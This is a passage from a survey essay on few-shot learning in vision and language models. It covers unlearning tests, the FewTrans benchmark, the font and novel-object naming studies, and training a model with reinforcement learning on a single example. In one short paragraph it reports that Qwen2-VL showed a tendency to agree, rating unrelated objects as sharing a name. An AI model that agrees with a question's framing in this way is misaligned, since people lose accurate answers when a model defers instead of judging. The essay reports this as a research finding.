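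Unlearning may damage more than its target. A model that had never seen a dog would still know about fur, ears and wolves, and a dog lover relies on that kind of knowledge to learn a new breed. If unlearning also removes that knowledge, the test is harder than learning a truly new class.

In one of two checks for this, Kravets and colleagues measured accuracy on five collections that they had neither removed nor deliberately protected, and it fell by about three points at most. But those collections contain food, textures, scenes, satellite images and plant diseases, which are mostly unlike dogs and cars. They also mention that removing a collection with a "biking" class hurts the recognition of motorbikes.

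The second check is better. They trained small versions of CLIP from scratch on ImageNet, some without any dogs, birds or vehicles and some on the full dataset, then made the second group unlearn the same classes. On the remaining classes, the models that had unlearned something were slightly more accurate than those that had never seen it (55% or 56% against 48% to 53%), so unlearning did little general harm. The few-shot methods did similarly badly on both kinds of model. With birds, for example, CoOp averaged 1.9% on the model that had never seen a bird and 4.7% on the model that had unlearned them.

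When nearly every score is close to zero, though, two sets of scores can easily agree. SEPRES scored high enough to show a difference, averaging 17.5% on the model that had never seen birds and 34.7% on the one that had unlearned them. Unlearning apparently left some knowledge of birds in the weights that SEPRES could recover, so its 56.4% in the main test probably overstates how well it would do on a new class.

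The low scores of the other methods may understate what a model can learn from one example. Copying one embedding per class gave Dhillon and colleagues 40.6% on 160-way tasks with one example, and their network had never trained on those classes. The 13 methods got between 3% and 12% after one example on the altered CLIP. Their test collections are finer-grained than ImageNet's rare classes, which explains some of the gap. But most of the 13 methods are also designed to use what CLIP already associates with a name. Kravets and colleagues left out methods that work without training, the closest relatives of Matching Networks, because these depend on CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. How well plain nearest-neighbour matching would work on the altered CLIP is still unknown.

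### The choice of model and the choice of method

If most of the ability comes from pre-training, the choice of pre-trained model should matter more than how one adapts it. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, tested this with FewTrans, a benchmark of ten image collections, including textures, sketches, satellite images and fungi. They drew 600 tasks from each collection, each task with two to 15 classes and up to ten examples per class.

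Training on a few examples requires choosing settings such as the learning rate. Earlier studies often chose these using hundreds of extra labelled pictures, which someone with only one picture of a giraffe doesn't have. Luo and colleagues instead ran every method with a grid of settings and averaged the answers.

When they adapted each model by plain fine-tuning, in which ordinary gradient descent adjusts all the weights, the models differed widely:

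| Pre-trained model | Pictures it learned from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million, labelled | 68.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1 million, labelled | 77.9% |
| BiT-R101 | 14 million, labelled | 79.5% |
| CLIP-base | 400 million, captioned | 82.7% |
| DINOv2-base | 142 million, unlabelled | 85.3% |

They then compared methods on the same model, CLIP's image encoder. Plain fine-tuning scored 81.0%, and seven more elaborate methods scored between 81.2% and 82.3%. When they added CLIP's text encoder, plain fine-tuning scored 82.7% and six methods designed for CLIP scored between 80.1% and 81.5%. These results extend Tian and colleagues' finding, from much smaller networks, that elaborate methods add little when the embedding is good.

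The pre-trained models differ in both design and training data, so the first table doesn't isolate the effect of data. But five modern networks trained on the same million ImageNet pictures scored within 0.6 points of one another, which suggests that design matters less than training data. DINOv2 beat CLIP after training on about a third as many pictures, so the number of pictures isn't the only thing that matters.

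In FewTrans, the rarer a collection's class names were in ordinary text, the more the examples helped (a rank correlation of 0.88). Fine-tuning CLIP on the examples raised its accuracy on everyday objects by two points, from a zero-shot score of 92.9%, but raised it from 46.0% to 77.2% on plant diseases and from 38.7% to 54.8% on fungi. Many of the fungi have Latin names such as *Agaricus cupreobrunneus*, which hardly ever appeared in CLIP's training captions. DINOv2, which was trained without text, reached 74.9% on the fungi.

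With one example per class, results vary widely around these averages, depending on which pictures the model happens to get. On satellite images, a small version of DINOv2 scored anywhere from under 50% to over 80%.

Fine-tuning can also still make a model forget what it has learned, the problem Vinyals and colleagues wanted to avoid in 2016. In Islam's main experiment, an object detector that knew 80 classes had to learn ten new ones from five pictures each. Fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on the old classes by 47 to 51 points. Islam also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write programs that set the weights for the new classes directly, without gradient descent. Of the 243 programs it wrote independently, 242 built each class's weights from the average embedding of its examples, the idea behind prototypical networks. Leaving the detector unchanged and sorting its features with a separate classifier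 worked better than any of these changes to the weights, and it can't cause forgetting.

### Fonts, invented objects and new species

Removing a class from a model is a roundabout way to find something it hasn't learned. Several studies instead use material that is hard, invented or recent.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Texture or Semantics?*, asked 13 models to name the font in an image of text. When the image showed an ordinary sentence and the models had no list of options, the best got 31% right. In a harder version, the image showed the name of one font printed in another, such as "Georgia" printed in Lobster. Without a list of options, no model got more than about 15% right, and in 70% of the errors the model gave the font named in the text. Six of the models also got pictures of single letters as examples. Going from one example to six raised accuracy by less than four percentage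 points.

The 15 fonts are common ones such as Arial, so this isn't a test of learning a new concept. The models date from the period of GPT-4o, and newer ones have long since surpassed them. Still, the result fits the theory of embeddings, since extra examples help little if the embedding barely separates two fonts.

*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the giraffe example by including invented objects. A model sees one picture of an object with a made-up name, then decides whether the name fits altered versions of it. The dataset has 30 familiar things such as a chair, 30 hybrids such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 objects that resemble nothing real. An image generator changed each one step by step, for instance by removing one part after another.

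The five models used the new name most readily for the invented objects and least for the familiar ones, so they tended to keep calling a chair a "chair" even when it had just been given the name "blomwich". Children do something similar when they assume that a new word belongs to the object they can't already name. The result also fits Ku and colleagues' finding that a network relies on its weights for labels that were stable during training.

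All the models could extend the name to some altered versions, but they extended it too far. On a scale from 1 (the name doesn't fit) to 7 (it does), 30 people gave average ratings below 3 after ten steps of removing parts of an object or bending it out of shape. Most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. People and models largely agreed that changes to parts and shape mattered more than changes to colour and background. They disagreed on how much an object could change before the name stopped applying, which the two-way tests with toddlers couldn't measure.

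Part of this may be a tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, two completely different objects and asked whether the same name could cover both, it gave a 6 in 30% of cases. The word "could" may also invite agreement. The five models were older or smaller, such as GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

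The newest test, *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026), includes recent commercial models. Its title comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who asked how a listener could know what a foreigner means by saying "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Each task has one picture of the target concept and a few pictures that are not examples of it, so the test isn't purely one-shot. The task doesn't name the concept, so a model without the examples can only guess, which would score 50%. Any score above that is a gain from the examples.

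In the first part, an image generator drew animals with a chosen shape, texture and pattern. Suppose the positive example is a cat-shaped animal with scales and stars. The concept could be any one of these properties, any two, or all three, which makes seven possibilities. A dog-shaped animal with scales and stars, given as a counterexample, rules out the three possibilities that don't involve the cat shape, leaving four. With the added information that a single property defines each concept, the answer must be the cat shape.

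Without any hint, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored 71% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 75%. When Ogata and colleagues told the models that one property out of shape, texture and pattern defined the concept, the scores rose to 89% and 90%. Ogata and colleagues treat the gap as a weakness because the models didn't work out which possibilities to consider. But without the hint, four meanings fit the evidence, and a cat-shaped animal with fur and spots belongs to only one of them, so some of the errors are reasonable answers to an ambiguous question. The hint supplies an inductive bias, which raised scores by about 15 to 17 points with the same examples.

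A nearest-neighbour rule can't do this task well. Three image models that compared embeddings, much as Matching Networks do, scored about 61%, mostly by relying on shape. The commercial models could use the examples to work out which property mattered, an ability that Huang and colleagues had found Omniglot and miniImageNet did not require.

The second part uses photographs of 297 species that biologists have described since 2025. Each task has one photograph of the new species and three of its relatives. The table gives the scores by how closely the relatives resemble the new species. Guessing again scores 50%.

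| Other animals come from the same | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| phylum | 98% | 93% |
| order | 83% | 82% |
| family | 79% | 80% |
| genus | 76% | 76% |

Giraffes and okapis belong to the same family, so the row for families is the closest published test of telling them apart. After correction for guessing, a score of 80% is like knowing the answer 60% of the time. Both models averaged about 86% across all five levels of relationship, as did Gemma 4 12B, a smaller model that anyone can download.

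The photographs may be less new to the models than the species names are, because a new frog usually looks much like frogs they have seen thousands of times. A recent model may also have trained on some of the articles that announced the species. Ogata and colleagues tested only models, so their results don't show how a biologist or a child would do on the same photographs. Still, these models had at most a handful of pictures of each species, so "hundreds or thousands" no longer describes how many they need to pick out a new kind of animal.

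### One training example, a million attempts

A separate line of work uses similar words for further training an existing language model on one example. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model already specialised in mathematics, on a single problem. Its score on a test of 500 other mathematics problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems gave.

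The method was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the problem many times, the program checks each final answer, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Wang and colleagues look most closely at another problem, which also worked well as the only training example. It asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The pressure is P = kAV³, where A is the sail's area and V is the wind speed, and the given values lead to V = ∛2048, about 12.7 miles per hour.

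The model could nearly solve the training problem before training began, answering 12.7 in 58% of 128 attempts. Training worked even though the official answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong. Each training step used 1,024 attempts at the problem, and the score on other problems was still rising long after the model had mastered this one. By 1,400 steps, the model had made about 1.4 million attempts, so training on one example was far from a single exposure to it.

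Wang and colleagues found two further signs that the training drew out skills the model already had. Part of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format, though this was also true of training on the full set of problems. And when they trained the model only to produce more varied text, without any reward, its score still rose by 27.4 points.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the method to other subjects. Training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved a model's answers in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several subjects worked better than natural ones. A mathematics problem contains no biology, so the model must have learned the biology it used during earlier training.
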